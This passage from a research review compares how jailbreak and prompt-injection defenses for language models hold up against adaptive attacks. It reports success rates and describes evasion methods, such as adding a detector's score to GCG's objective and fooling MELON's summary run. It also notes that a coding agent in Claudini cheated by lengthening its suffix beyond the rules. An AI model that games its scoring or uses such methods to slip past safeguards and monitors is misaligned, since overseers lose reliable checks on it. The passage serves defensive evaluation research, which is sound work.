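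On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defense, so its score of zero can't show whether any defense helped. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits their results on the other three models but not on this one. The drop may be partly luck, since they ran one search per case and report that results vary a lot between runs. But every defense on GPT-5 Mini had an ASR of at most 81%, so the headline figure of more than 90% depends on the model as well as the defense. They expect a larger budget to raise the lower figures.

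### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. The search attack succeeded on 20 (69%), while people, taken together, succeeded on all 29. But several hundred people might attempt a scenario, and the search ran only once. The search attack beat two of the three people who attempted every scenario. The contest shows that successful attacks existed where the search had found none, but it doesn't show that a typical person is better than the search.

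The success rate per submission was much lower. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON might therefore help a provider that bans accounts after a few dozen suspicious attempts, even though it fails against a large group of attackers.

These rates are only a rough guide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptGuard appeared to raise the attack success rate from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers, so the increase is probably due to differences in who the attackers were or how much practice they had.

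### None of the twelve acts on decoding

The study is indirect evidence about SafeBeam, red flag tokens and similar defenses, because none of the twelve defenses it covers changes, filters or stops text while the model is generating it. Circuit breakers come closest. They take effect during generation, but they work through the model's weights.

Some of these results should carry over to systems that use a beam filter or a short-circuit. The search and reinforcement learning attacks need only a reply and a score, so a researcher could run them against such systems. With either defense, the attacker has to get the unwanted output without setting off a detector. Circuit breakers, which had limited GCG's success rate to 2.5% on Llama 3 8B, failed every time against prompts written in ordinary language.

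The exact percentages may not carry over to jailbreaks, because prompt injection gives a detector less evidence. In many of the AgentDojo tests, the attacker wanted the agent to send an e-mail that looked harmless. A jailbreak has to produce harmful text, which is what decoding-level defenses look for. The reset token is the most similar defense that has been tested against an informed attack, and its highest measured ASR was 60%, from an attack that ignored the token. Nasr and colleagues didn't test it, so their study doesn't show whether their attacks would have raised its ASR above 90%.

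### Adding the detector to the attack's objective

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), is more directly relevant to defenses that use a warning token. Zhan, Fang and colleagues succeeded in more than 50% of their attacks against each of eight defenses. They had full access to the agents and defenses, and used 100 test cases on two small agents running on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B.

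Against detectors, they changed what GCG was trying to minimize:

$$J(S) = \alpha\,A(S) + (1-\alpha)\,D(S)$$

Here S is the string that the attacker adds to the text. A is low when the agent is likely to use the attacker's chosen tool, D is low when the detector is likely to call the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. If the agent and the detector divided text into tokens differently, the attack alternated between lowering A and lowering D. A classifier trained to detect injections caught 61% of the original attacks, but 1% of the new ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. A language model acting as a detector caught 34% of the original attacks on the Vicuna agent and 72% on the Llama agent, but none of the new ones.

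An attacker could use the same objective against a harm tag or red flag by replacing the detector's score with the tag's probability. The published tests of SafeBeam and the red flag token did not include the probability term.

Zhan and colleagues also measured how much it helped to design the attack around the defense. Against a filter that rejects improbable text, strings from ordinary GCG succeeded 24% of the time on the Vicuna agent, compared with 76% for strings designed to get past the filter. Against a program that paraphrases the untrusted text, the success rate on the Llama agent rose from 8% to 54%. Some of the gain against the filter may come from the search method, because the adapted attack also switched to one that writes more natural text.

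These models were small, and Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defenses. They optimized only for the agent's first action, so the attack was weaker when stealing data required a second step. With Vicuna, the attack succeeded in 90% of one-step cases and 68% of data-theft cases, averaged over the defenses.

In a later study, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven of the same defenses on two small models and found a much smaller increase than Nasr and colleagues did. They compared the strongest static attack on each defense with the strongest of six adaptive attacks. The average ASR rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. This may still overstate the increase, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases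 selected as vulnerable. They also report that their own defense, RETA, kept the ASR of all six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is promising, but outside researchers have found weaknesses in many defenses that passed their developers' own adaptive tests.

### From one attempt to fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, measured how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model tried to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged review score. The attacker had access to its earlier attempts, but the defender started each round with no record of them. The defenders had no protection beyond their ordinary training and instructions.

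| Defender | ASR after 1 round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the tests stopped at 15 rounds. The conference abstract gives slightly higher final figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 tests, while an attacker without that history succeeded in none, although it also had 15 attempts. By contrast, Bayoumi and colleagues had found that reading the replies added little to trying again. The attacker without the history may have failed because a model that can't see its earlier attempts keeps producing similar ones, but three scenarios are too few to settle the question.

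The benchmark's researchers also re-sent the messages from 62 successful attacks without changing them. The messages worked in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against the other two models. A static attack set collected on one model can therefore greatly understate how vulnerable another model is.

A simple defense helped in some of these scenarios. An added paragraph told the defender to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the paragraph reduced successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none, but the paragraph made no difference when the attacker was trying to get a password.

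### A defense that held

Some defenses, called out-of-band defenses, work outside the model and don't have to decide whether a text is malicious. One of them, Progent, checks every tool call against rules about which tools and inputs the agent may use, and a program blocks any call the rules don't allow.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with an attack aimed at its weakest part, the language model that writes and updates its rules. The attack described the malicious action as a routine step the user had already approved, so that the model would allow it.

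| AgentDojo tasks | No defense, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The ASR stayed low, but the test was small. It used one agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, eight user tasks from each group and one handwritten attack. The workspace tasks don't test Progent because the attack failed even without it. The Slack percentages are consistent with about 40 cases per run, in which case the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% means two or three fewer successful attacks per run. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with nearly identical results, but they used the same tasks each time, so the repeats don't make the sample larger.

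An informed attacker could also have used the fixed attack, so the achievable success rate is at least 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to fool the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to obey. *RATION* also reports that a handwritten attack on its own defense did worse than the benchmark's static attacks. It suggests that the static attacks were stronger because someone had already optimized them against another agent, an advantage that knowing the defense did not offset.

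*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses a language model to write and improve attacks, provides better evidence that Progent is hard to beat. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, its attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defense. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where information came from before allowing an action, also resisted the attacks well. Nasr and colleagues had left CaMeL out of their study because it plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, so the attack could not succeed in most of their scenarios.

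Progent's protection also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, from 45% to 27% in the test by Narisetty and colleagues. The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, though they are open about the limits of their test.

There is little reason to expect decoding-level defenses to be as resilient as Progent. Progent can block a payment without judging the text that led to it, whereas SafeBeam and the red flag token depend on a model's learned estimate of harm, which an attacker can try to change.

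### What the gap measures

Several comparisons suggest that knowing the defense explains only part of the difference between static and adaptive attack success rates, although the difference is often described as the value of that knowledge.

| Test | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues: GPT-5 Mini, no defense | 0% | 75% | Search instead of a fixed prompt |
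| Nasr and colleagues: MELON on Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 95% | Knowledge of the defense |
| Zhan and colleagues: paraphrasing, Llama agent | 8% | 54% | An objective that includes the defense |
| *Adaptive Adversaries*: three scenarios | 0 of 36 | 13 of 36 | Memory of earlier attempts |
| Ma and colleagues: DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini | 5.7% | 33.4% | A better search with the same number of tries |

GPT-5 Mini had no defense, so the increase there can't have come from knowledge of one. In the most informative case, MELON, the fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time, a search that didn't use knowledge of the defense 76%, and a search that did 95%. Roughly three-quarters of the increase therefore came from searching and one-quarter from knowledge of the defense. MELON runs the agent a second time, asking it only to summarize what its tools returned. The search that used knowledge of the defense got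 around this second run by producing instructions that applied during the real task but not during a summary.

Knowing the defense matters far more when the defense disrupts the attack method itself. Paraphrasing destroys the exact wording that GCG relies on, so ordinary GCG was almost useless against it on the Llama agent. For decoding-level defenses, this knowledge could matter a lot or a little, depending on the attack. A search that judges only the final answer might get past a beam filter without knowing that it exists, while GCG might need an extra term in its loss to account for the harm tag.

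Adaptive attacks can also be weaker than fixed ones. Against DataFilter, a filter that removes injected instructions, the best of four earlier adaptive attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time (the figure in the table), while AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 12.6% of the time.

Judge error probably explains little of the gap in the agent tests, where a program can check whether the agent sent the e-mail or made the payment. It matters more for RPO and circuit breakers, because the reinforcement learning attack was rewarded partly on the HarmBench classifier's score and could learn to draw out answers that satisfy the classifier without giving harmful help. Nasr and colleagues caught their attacker exploiting a different score by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so such tricks are unlikely to account for the 98% and 100% success rates.

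### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

After breaking thirteen image defenses, Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to the defense. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly challenged this conclusion with a program that assembled attacks from known components. Across 24 image defenses, the program clearly beat AutoAttack on ten and did about as well or better on the rest. According to the paper, though, a fully automated method still could not invent a truly new attack.

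*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published image defenses when given each defense's paper and code. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the defenses that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those with their original research code. The best agent on the original code broke 21%. These figures are from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

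*Claudini* (2026) had coding agents write, test and repeatedly improve new attack algorithms, starting from more than 30 existing methods. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the best existing method succeeded on 48% of 40 harmful requests and the best new one on 80%. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the figures were 82% and 100%, although the agents had developed the winning methods on unrelated models.

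The agents mostly recombined and tuned known ideas. One also began to cheat, for example by making its suffix longer than the rules allowed, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out requests. The paper argues that any new defense should at least withstand such attacks.

That would be a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't replace the work Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The agents in *Claudini* improved the search for a given output, but the researchers had chosen which output would defeat the classifier. The decisive step against JBShield was choosing which of two scores to lower, and a better optimizer with the wrong objective could have missed it.

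*AutoDojo* automates some of that diagnosis. A language model uses the results of earlier attempts to predict what kind of defense is active and write a new attack. Six rounds raised the ASR against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 0% to 28%. The model has information about common types of defense but not about which one it faces, so it is less informed than the attacker in the 2018 definition. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter, with a different agent and up to 800 queries.

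Developers have started to use these tools on their own defenses. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, used GPT-5.4 with *AutoDojo* and two other attack programs to produce separate attacks against each defense it compared. This is fairer than optimizing an attack against one defense and replaying it on the others, as *RATION* did. Adaptive testing is still uneven, however. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) describes earlier adaptive tests of web-agent defenses as limited in scope and notes that the work on one such defense, DeAction, did not consider tailored attacks.

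The 2020 claim that no single attack works on every defense was correct, but it is no longer a good reason to skip an adaptive test. A developer can give an AI agent the paper and code for the defense, along with a computing budget, then check by hand any attacks that seem to succeed. If the agent fails, a person still has to find out whether it understood the defense.

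## What recent papers on decoding defenses test

Coding agents can now do much of the work of attacking a new defense, so researchers who propose one can test it more thoroughly than was practical in 2023. Five questions help to show whether they did:

1. Does the paper state a threat model?
2. Did the attack's search run through the complete defended decoder, or did the researchers only send it finished prompts?
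3. Did the attack's objective target the signal that the defense relies on?
4. Does the paper give the attacker's budget?
5. Did people who knew how the defense worked try to break it by hand?

The second question matters because a search that runs on the bare model can't learn what the defense blocks.

This section covers eight defenses: SafeDecoding, AlignBeam, value-filtered decoding, SafeThink, LADE, SafeBeam, the red flag token and TrajGuard. They give a rough picture of current practice, since the sample is small and hand-picked. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 63 distinct jailbreak defenses in a review of the field, so these eight can show that a testing practice exists but not how common it is.

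### Borrowing another model's caution

SafeDecoding (2024) runs a model alongside an "expert" copy with extra safety training. It chooses among tokens that are likely under both, and raises the probabilities of those that are more likely under the expert than under the original.

Mia and colleagues re-tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with 50 AdvBench requests and nine existing attacks. These are the attack success rates:

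| Attack | No defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76% | 28% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 40% |
| DeepInception | 42% | 44% |
| TAP | 40% | 24% |
| Cipher | 40% | 0% |
| PAIR | 22% | 16% |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 6% |
| ICA | 2% | 0% |
| GCG | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 34.0% | 17.6% |

SafeDecoding cut the average attack success rate roughly in half, but an attacker can choose the method that works best. DeepInception, which puts every request into the same template, succeeded on 44% of requests with the defense in place, one request more than without it.

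GCG scored zero without any defense, so its zero against SafeDecoding is not evidence of protection. The description of the experiment also leaves out whether the researchers reran PAIR and similar attacks for each defense or reused prompts they had found on the undefended model.

Lee and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with their own defense on six models and found that SafeDecoding gave no consistent benefit. It stopped all five attacks on Llama 2-7B. On Mistral 7B, the attacks averaged 36.6 harmful answers with or without SafeDecoding. On Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN got no harmful answers from the undefended model, but it got 23 from 50 prompts when SafeDecoding was on.

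That last result is the reverse of what Mia and colleagues found on the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B. On similar undefended models, one team measured a 0% success rate for AutoDAN and the other measured 76%. The difference probably comes more from how each team ran the attack than from the models, and it is larger than the effect of most defenses.

AlignBeam extends the idea to pairs of models that divide text into different tokens. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) designed it mainly for specialist models, such as medical or financial ones, that lost much of their safety training during fine-tuning. A small, well-aligned "anchor" model predicts the next token alongside the specialist. AlignBeam converts each of the anchor's 50 likeliest tokens to text, finds the matching token d in the specialist's vocabulary, and blends the two probabilities:

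$$f(d) = \alpha\,P_{\text{anchor}}(d) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{specialist}}(d)$$

Suppose α is 0.5 and the anchor gives a refusing first word a probability of 0.80 and a compliant one 0.02, while the specialist gives them 0.05 and 0.70. The blended values are 0.425 and 0.36, so a refusal becomes the more likely opening. AlignBeam normally blends only the first six tokens. It does this for three candidate openings, lets the specialist finish all three answers alone, and returns the one a small judge model rates safest. The printed algorithm doesn't specify what to return if the judge rates all three as too harmful.

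Across five models, AlignBeam raised the refusal rate for plain harmful requests from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on standard HarmBench. On WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreaks, the rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. Chawla and colleagues explain that AlignBeam only partly blocks attacks that place the harm after the blended opening.

For the finance model, refusals on WildJailbreak fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. The paper attributes this to different wording and says that a judge found the answers safer, but its full results show that the judge's safety score also fell, from 43.2% to 41.4%. AlignBeam also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse far more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Refusals on XSTest, which measures this problem, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

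The paper puts "multi-turn jailbreaks and adaptive attacks" out of scope. The obvious targets for an attacker who knows the defense would be the short blended opening, which the fixed test had already shown to be weak, and the anchor. Because the anchor's weights are public, an attacker could search for a suffix that works on both models at once.

### Scoring text as the model writes it

Value-filtered decoding gives each possible next token a value, which is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model continues from there. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, allow only tokens whose value reaches a threshold c:

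$$V_t = P(\text{safe answer}\mid x, y_{1:t}), \qquad \pi_c(y_t) \propto \pi(y_t)\,\mathbf{1}[V_t \ge c]$$

Here x is the request, y_{1:t} is the answer up to and including the new token, and π is the model's ordinary probability for that token. Tokens that pass keep their relative probabilities, so the filter leaves most safe text unchanged. In practice, a small network estimates the value from the model's hidden states. The program draws several tokens and accepts the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value, so, like SafeBeam, it can still produce harmful text when every option is bad.

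The paper's main guarantee concerns false alarms. If the values were exact, the chance of interfering with an answer that would have been safe anyway could not exceed

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

where p is the chance that the unfiltered model answers a given request safely, and the average covers the requests behind those safe answers. If p is 0.9 for every request and c is 0.3, the bound is about 5%. Because real estimates contain errors, Einbinder and colleagues also describe a way to set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

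None of this limits how many harmful answers the filter misses under attack. With exact values, the filter would make answers to every request, including jailbreaks, at least as safe as without it. But the network only estimates these values, and an attacker would look for requests where the estimates are wrong.

The main experiments use prompts from three safety datasets and no jailbreak attacks. The word "adversarial" refers to a mathematical model in which errors push every value toward or across the threshold. In a separate experiment, the researchers added random noise to the estimates. Even when the noise was twice as large as the normal variation in the values, the share of harmless answers on one dataset hardly changed, going from 93.5% to 94.5%.

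Random errors don't simulate an attack well because they point in all directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker would push the estimates for harmful text upward every time. The same language model also labeled the value network's training data and scored the answers, so the evaluation could miss mistakes that the judge and the value network share.

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a defense for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. SafeThink uses a safety classifier to score the reasoning after each step. If the score falls below a threshold, it rejects the step, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely", and lets the model try again. Steering only the first one to three steps was usually enough.

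They tested six open models that accept images and text on four collections of existing jailbreaks. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 63.3% to 5.7% for one model on JailbreakV-28K, and from 69.1% to 5.7% for another on Hades, a set of attacks hidden in images. Accuracy on a test of visual mathematics hardly changed. The scoring was stricter than usual because a jailbreak counted as successful if any of three answers contained harmful material, even if only in the reasoning.

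In one experiment, they sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step on three models under jailbreak attacks and picked the safest, without inserting the phrase. Even the safest candidate stayed below the threshold, but when they inserted the phrase, two candidates were enough to reach it. This supports the concern that a filter like SafeBeam can't produce a safe answer when a jailbreak has made nearly every continuation harmful.

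The test is weaker evidence that the defense works against new attacks. Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 samples set aside from the same four collections, so it was selected for jailbreaks very similar to the ones in the test. The main experiments also include no attack that tries to keep the classifier's score high while the reasoning turns harmful.

### A filter whose inventors attacked it

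LADE is the exception. Lee and colleagues noticed that a model's probabilities for its first token contain information about a request even when the likeliest token does not. They compared the average probabilities for harmful and harmless requests, and kept the 500 tokens that differed most. For a new request q, LADE puts the probabilities of those tokens into a list x(q), rescales the list, and measures its average distance from the five most similar lists in a stored set of harmful requests:

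$$d(q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j\in N_5(q)} \lVert \mathbf{x}(q)-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert_2$$

It blocks the request if d(q) is at or below a threshold. The whole decision takes about 34 milliseconds and happens before the model writes anything.

LADE's main tests use five existing attacks, but an appendix adds an attacker who knows every component of the defense, including the 500 tokens, the stored requests and the threshold. This attack keeps GCG's usual objective and adds a second one that pushes d(q) above the threshold. For comparison, Lee and colleagues attacked four separate classifiers in the same way, lowering each one's harm score. Every attack used 50 harmful prompts, 200 steps and 128 candidates per step, with Llama 3 8B as the target.

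| Detector | Ordinary GCG prompts caught | Prompts from the informed attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

LADE did best, but it still missed 26 of the 50 prompts. Lee and colleagues call it "not fully robust to adaptive attacks". They suggest that LADE did better because it reads the same model that the attacker is trying to jailbreak. A request that changes the model's first-token probabilities enough to look harmless may also fail to draw out a harmful answer. With a separate classifier, an attacker can fool the defense without changing how the main model behaves.

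The result fits this explanation, and a difference of 24 catches to WildGuard's 11 would not easily arise by chance. But the search may have been too short, since its budget of 25,600 candidates per request was a tenth of GCG's standard budget. When the researchers ran a stronger attack, LADE's detection rate halved to 24%.

These percentages are detection rates, not attack success rates, and a prompt that gets past LADE can still be refused. In the paper's main tests, ordinary GCG obtained no harmful answers from Llama 3 8B even without a defense, so many of the 26 prompts that LADE missed may have been useless to an attacker. The appendix doesn't report how many of them produced harmful answers. On three other models, LADE caught about 40% on average. Ordinary GCG had been much more successful on two of those models, so grading the answers there would have been more informative.

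An older attack, AutoDAN, did defeat LADE on one model, Gemma 7B. It obtained harmful answers on 42 of 50 prompts with no defense and 41 with LADE. Lee and colleagues then stored examples of AutoDAN prompts that had escaped detection. This raised the detection rate on other AutoDAN prompts from 42.0% to 93.5%, but false alarms on harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 5.4%.

They then ran a new attack on the repaired version, as the 2018 definition requires, and detection on Llama 3 8B fell from 96% to 48%. If they had stopped at the AutoDAN result, they could have presented the repair as a solution.

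SafeThink's main experiments used Llama Guard 3 as the monitor. In the comparison above, that classifier caught every ordinary GCG prompt but only 2% of those from the informed attack. SafeThink may be harder to fool because its monitor also scores the model's reasoning, which an attacker controls only indirectly. The classifier's record is still a good reason to test SafeThink against an informed attack.

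### The answers side by side

None of the papers reports that people who knew the defense tried to break it by hand, so the table leaves out the fifth question. "Not stated" means that the paper's main text does not give the information.

| Defense | Threat model | What went through the full defense | Did the objective target the defense's signal? | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding, re-tested by Mia and colleagues | Mainly black-box, with a stronger white-box attacker | Finished prompts; search not stated | No | 50 requests per attack; search not stated |
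| AlignBeam | Not stated, but excludes adaptive attacks | Fixed prompts | No | No search |
| Value-filtered decoding | Not stated | Ordinary prompts | No | No attack |
| SafeThink | Text and image jailbreaks; attacker's knowledge not stated | Fixed prompts and images | No | Three answers per prompt |
| LADE, main tests | Not stated | Finished prompts; search not stated | No | 50 to 104 prompts per attack; search not stated |
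| LADE, informed attack | White-box, with full knowledge of LADE | The search, using LADE's exact score | Yes | 200 steps of 128 candidates |
| SafeBeam, GCG test | Weight access, implied by GCG | Finished suffixes | No | 500 steps |
| Red flag token | The provider runs the model and hides the flag | Finished attacks | No | Up to 16 answers or 70 steps |
| TrajGuard | "Graybox" | Finished prompts | No | None for an attack on the monitor |

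Only LADE's row has a "yes" in the fourth column, and it refers to a test in an appendix that did not grade the model's answers. LADE is also a borderline member of the group, because it makes its decision before generation begins. The table contains no attack aimed at the defense's own signal for any defense in the sample that acts throughout an answer. The reset token, which is not in the table, was tested against such an attack.

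Stating a threat model made little difference to the tests. Mia and colleagues mention an attacker who has information about the defense, but ran the same nine attacks on all 16 defenses they compared.

### Admitting the gap, and using the word

Some researchers carefully describe an attacker who knows the defense but leave that attacker out of their experiments. Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) are unusually clear about this omission in *AlcaTRAz*. AlcaTRAz is a prompt-level defense that inserts punctuation marks at chosen points in a request to disrupt the exact wording that many jailbreaks depend on. An evolutionary search chose the points and characters by evolving 50 candidate rules over 105 generations.

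Reš and colleagues define three attackers. The defense-unaware attacker builds jailbreaks for the bare model. The defense-aware attacker knows that some prompt-level defense is active, but not which rule it uses. The rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can optimize against the whole system. Reš and colleagues say that their fixed attacks represent only the defense-unaware attacker. They call the defense-aware attacker realistic but do not test one, and they make no claim about the rule-aware attacker. The abstract also states that they did not consider adaptive attackers.

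Within that limit, the evidence is broad, covering 33 models and 22 kinds of attack. The most common harm score fell from 10 out of 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The rule might offer much less protection against an informed attacker. It is fixed and not random, so anyone who has it can calculate exactly what the model will receive.

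Admitting that a defense wasn't tested against attackers who know about it keeps readers from relying on the result too much, but they still don't know how well the defense would work against those attackers. Chawla and colleagues leave the same question open for AlignBeam.

Other papers call an attack "adaptive" without making clear, at that point in the paper, what it adapted to. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studies models that learned to reason about safety from a stronger model's examples. Its method samples eight answers and compares the trained model's hidden state at the end of each answer with the hidden state of the original model, before this training, for the same text. It returns the answer for which the two states are least similar, on the theory that unsafe answers come from habits the original model retained.

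This cut ASR by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks compared with taking a single answer, but it also lowered accuracy by 8% to 11% on two ability tests. Pathmanathan and Huang also list among their contributions that the method remains effective against "adaptive attacks".

The 2018 definition would require an attack that uses knowledge of the similarity score, for example by searching for requests that produce harmful answers with low similarity. Running standard PAIR would not be enough, because it receives no information about that score. The STShield paper still called PAIR adaptive, so readers can judge whether an attack uses knowledge of the defense much better from its objective than from that label.

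### Why researchers test less than they could

The papers say little about why they omit informed attacks, so any explanation is partly guesswork. Their experimental details suggest three reasons.

The first is computing time. One of the models that Ghosal and colleagues tested takes about eight seconds per answer with SafeThink, so running 100 fixed prompts once takes about 13 minutes. The search by Nasr and colleagues could make 800 queries per request. At eight seconds per query, that would take nearly two hours per request, and more than a week for 100 requests on one machine running one query at a time. Comparing several defenses multiplies the time, because each needs its own search.

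But computing time explains only part of the omission. An attack that used 90 queries per request, as PAIR does, would take about 20 hours for the same 100 requests. These are small models, and Chawla and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single GPU. The LADE paper reports an informed attack, kept manageable by limiting it to 50 prompts.

Weak automated attacks are another likely reason. The natural way to attack a decoding-level defense is to add a term to GCG, but GCG now often fails on its own, as it did in tests by Mia and colleagues. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it got one harmful answer from 50 prompts on Llama 2-7B and none on Llama 3 8B or Qwen3-8B. Researchers who start from such a weak attack and again get no harmful answers may drop the experiment or report a result that makes the defense look stronger than it is.

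The last reason is that benchmarking favors comparable numbers. Chawla and colleagues used each benchmark's official judge so that readers could compare their results directly with earlier ones. A fixed list of prompts also makes results easier to compare. Results from an attack built for one defense are harder to compare, because the attack's success rate depends on its designers' skill as well as on the defense. Researchers who attack their own method vigorously may also report worse results than rivals who don't.

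The LADE appendix offers a way around this problem by testing every detector with the same base search, number of prompts and budget, and changing only the evasion term. This makes the comparison reasonably fair without testing every defense on identical text.

### What a fixed test is still good for

A fixed test can be enough to reject a defense. If DeepInception's standard template succeeds on 44% of requests despite SafeDecoding, no tailored attack is needed to show that the protection is inadequate on that model. WildJailbreak was enough to show the same for AlignBeam.

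Testing with published jailbreaks also measures protection against people who copy them, which matters to any operator of a public chatbot. And it can cover far more combinations of model and attack than testing with tailored attacks. AlcaTRAz's 33 models and 22 kinds of attack make 726 combinations, and building a separate informed attack for each would be a very large project.

With fixed prompts, researchers can study a mechanism by changing one setting and keeping everything else the same. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlignBeam's refusal rate on AdvBench was 30.4% when the anchor influenced only the choice of starting words. Three blended steps raised it to 92.7%, and going beyond six added little. Developers can use the same approach to check whether a software update has broken a defense.

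Defenses also need testing on harmless requests, and these test sets can be fixed because the people who send such requests aren't trying to defeat the defense. In the comparison by Mia and colleagues, a defense called Prompt Guard had an ASR of zero against all nine attacks, but only because it blocked everything, including every harmless XSTest request.

Fixed tests are much less reliable for ranking defenses that do well on them. Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and LADE all caught at least 99.7% of ordinary GCG prompts, so a reader would reasonably have considered them equal. Against the informed attack, their detection rates were 2%, 22% and 48%, respectively.

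A defense with good scores can also have a serious weakness. In Mia and colleagues' comparison of 16 defenses, JBShield's average ASR on Llama 3.1 8B was 3.6%, far better than SafeDecoding's 17.6%. Yet on the closely related Llama 3 8B, Derya and Sunar's informed attacks had defeated JBShield's detector on 47 of 100 requests. SafeDecoding might do just as badly against an attacker who knew how it worked, but neither re-test included one.

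## How deployed safeguards are tested

Companies that sell access to large models ask people to attack their safeguards by hand, a test missing from the papers on decoding defenses. Some of these safeguards can also stop an answer partway through. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

### A classifier that can stop an answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard Anthropic's Claude models. One screens the request. The other checks the answer as it is generated, using a separate model instead of a warning token. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and a program stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

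Both classifiers are fine-tuned language models. Their training data comes from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that permits high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges, and the developers add variants by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The output classifier then learns to minimize

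$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1\mid t_{1:k})\big)$$

where t_{1:k} is the first k tokens of a T-token answer, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful, BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and the first term keeps the classifier good at ordinary next-token prediction. Because y describes the whole answer, the classifier learns to predict harm from the opening words.

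### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated over two months. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

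The participants knew more than ordinary users. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the program, told them which of their answers had passed grading and allowed them one retry. They did not have the trained classifiers, so they resembled the limited-knowledge attacker in the 2017 study of image detectors. The program followed Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than most of the academic tests did.

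None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. When the graders required full detail, no report answered more than five.

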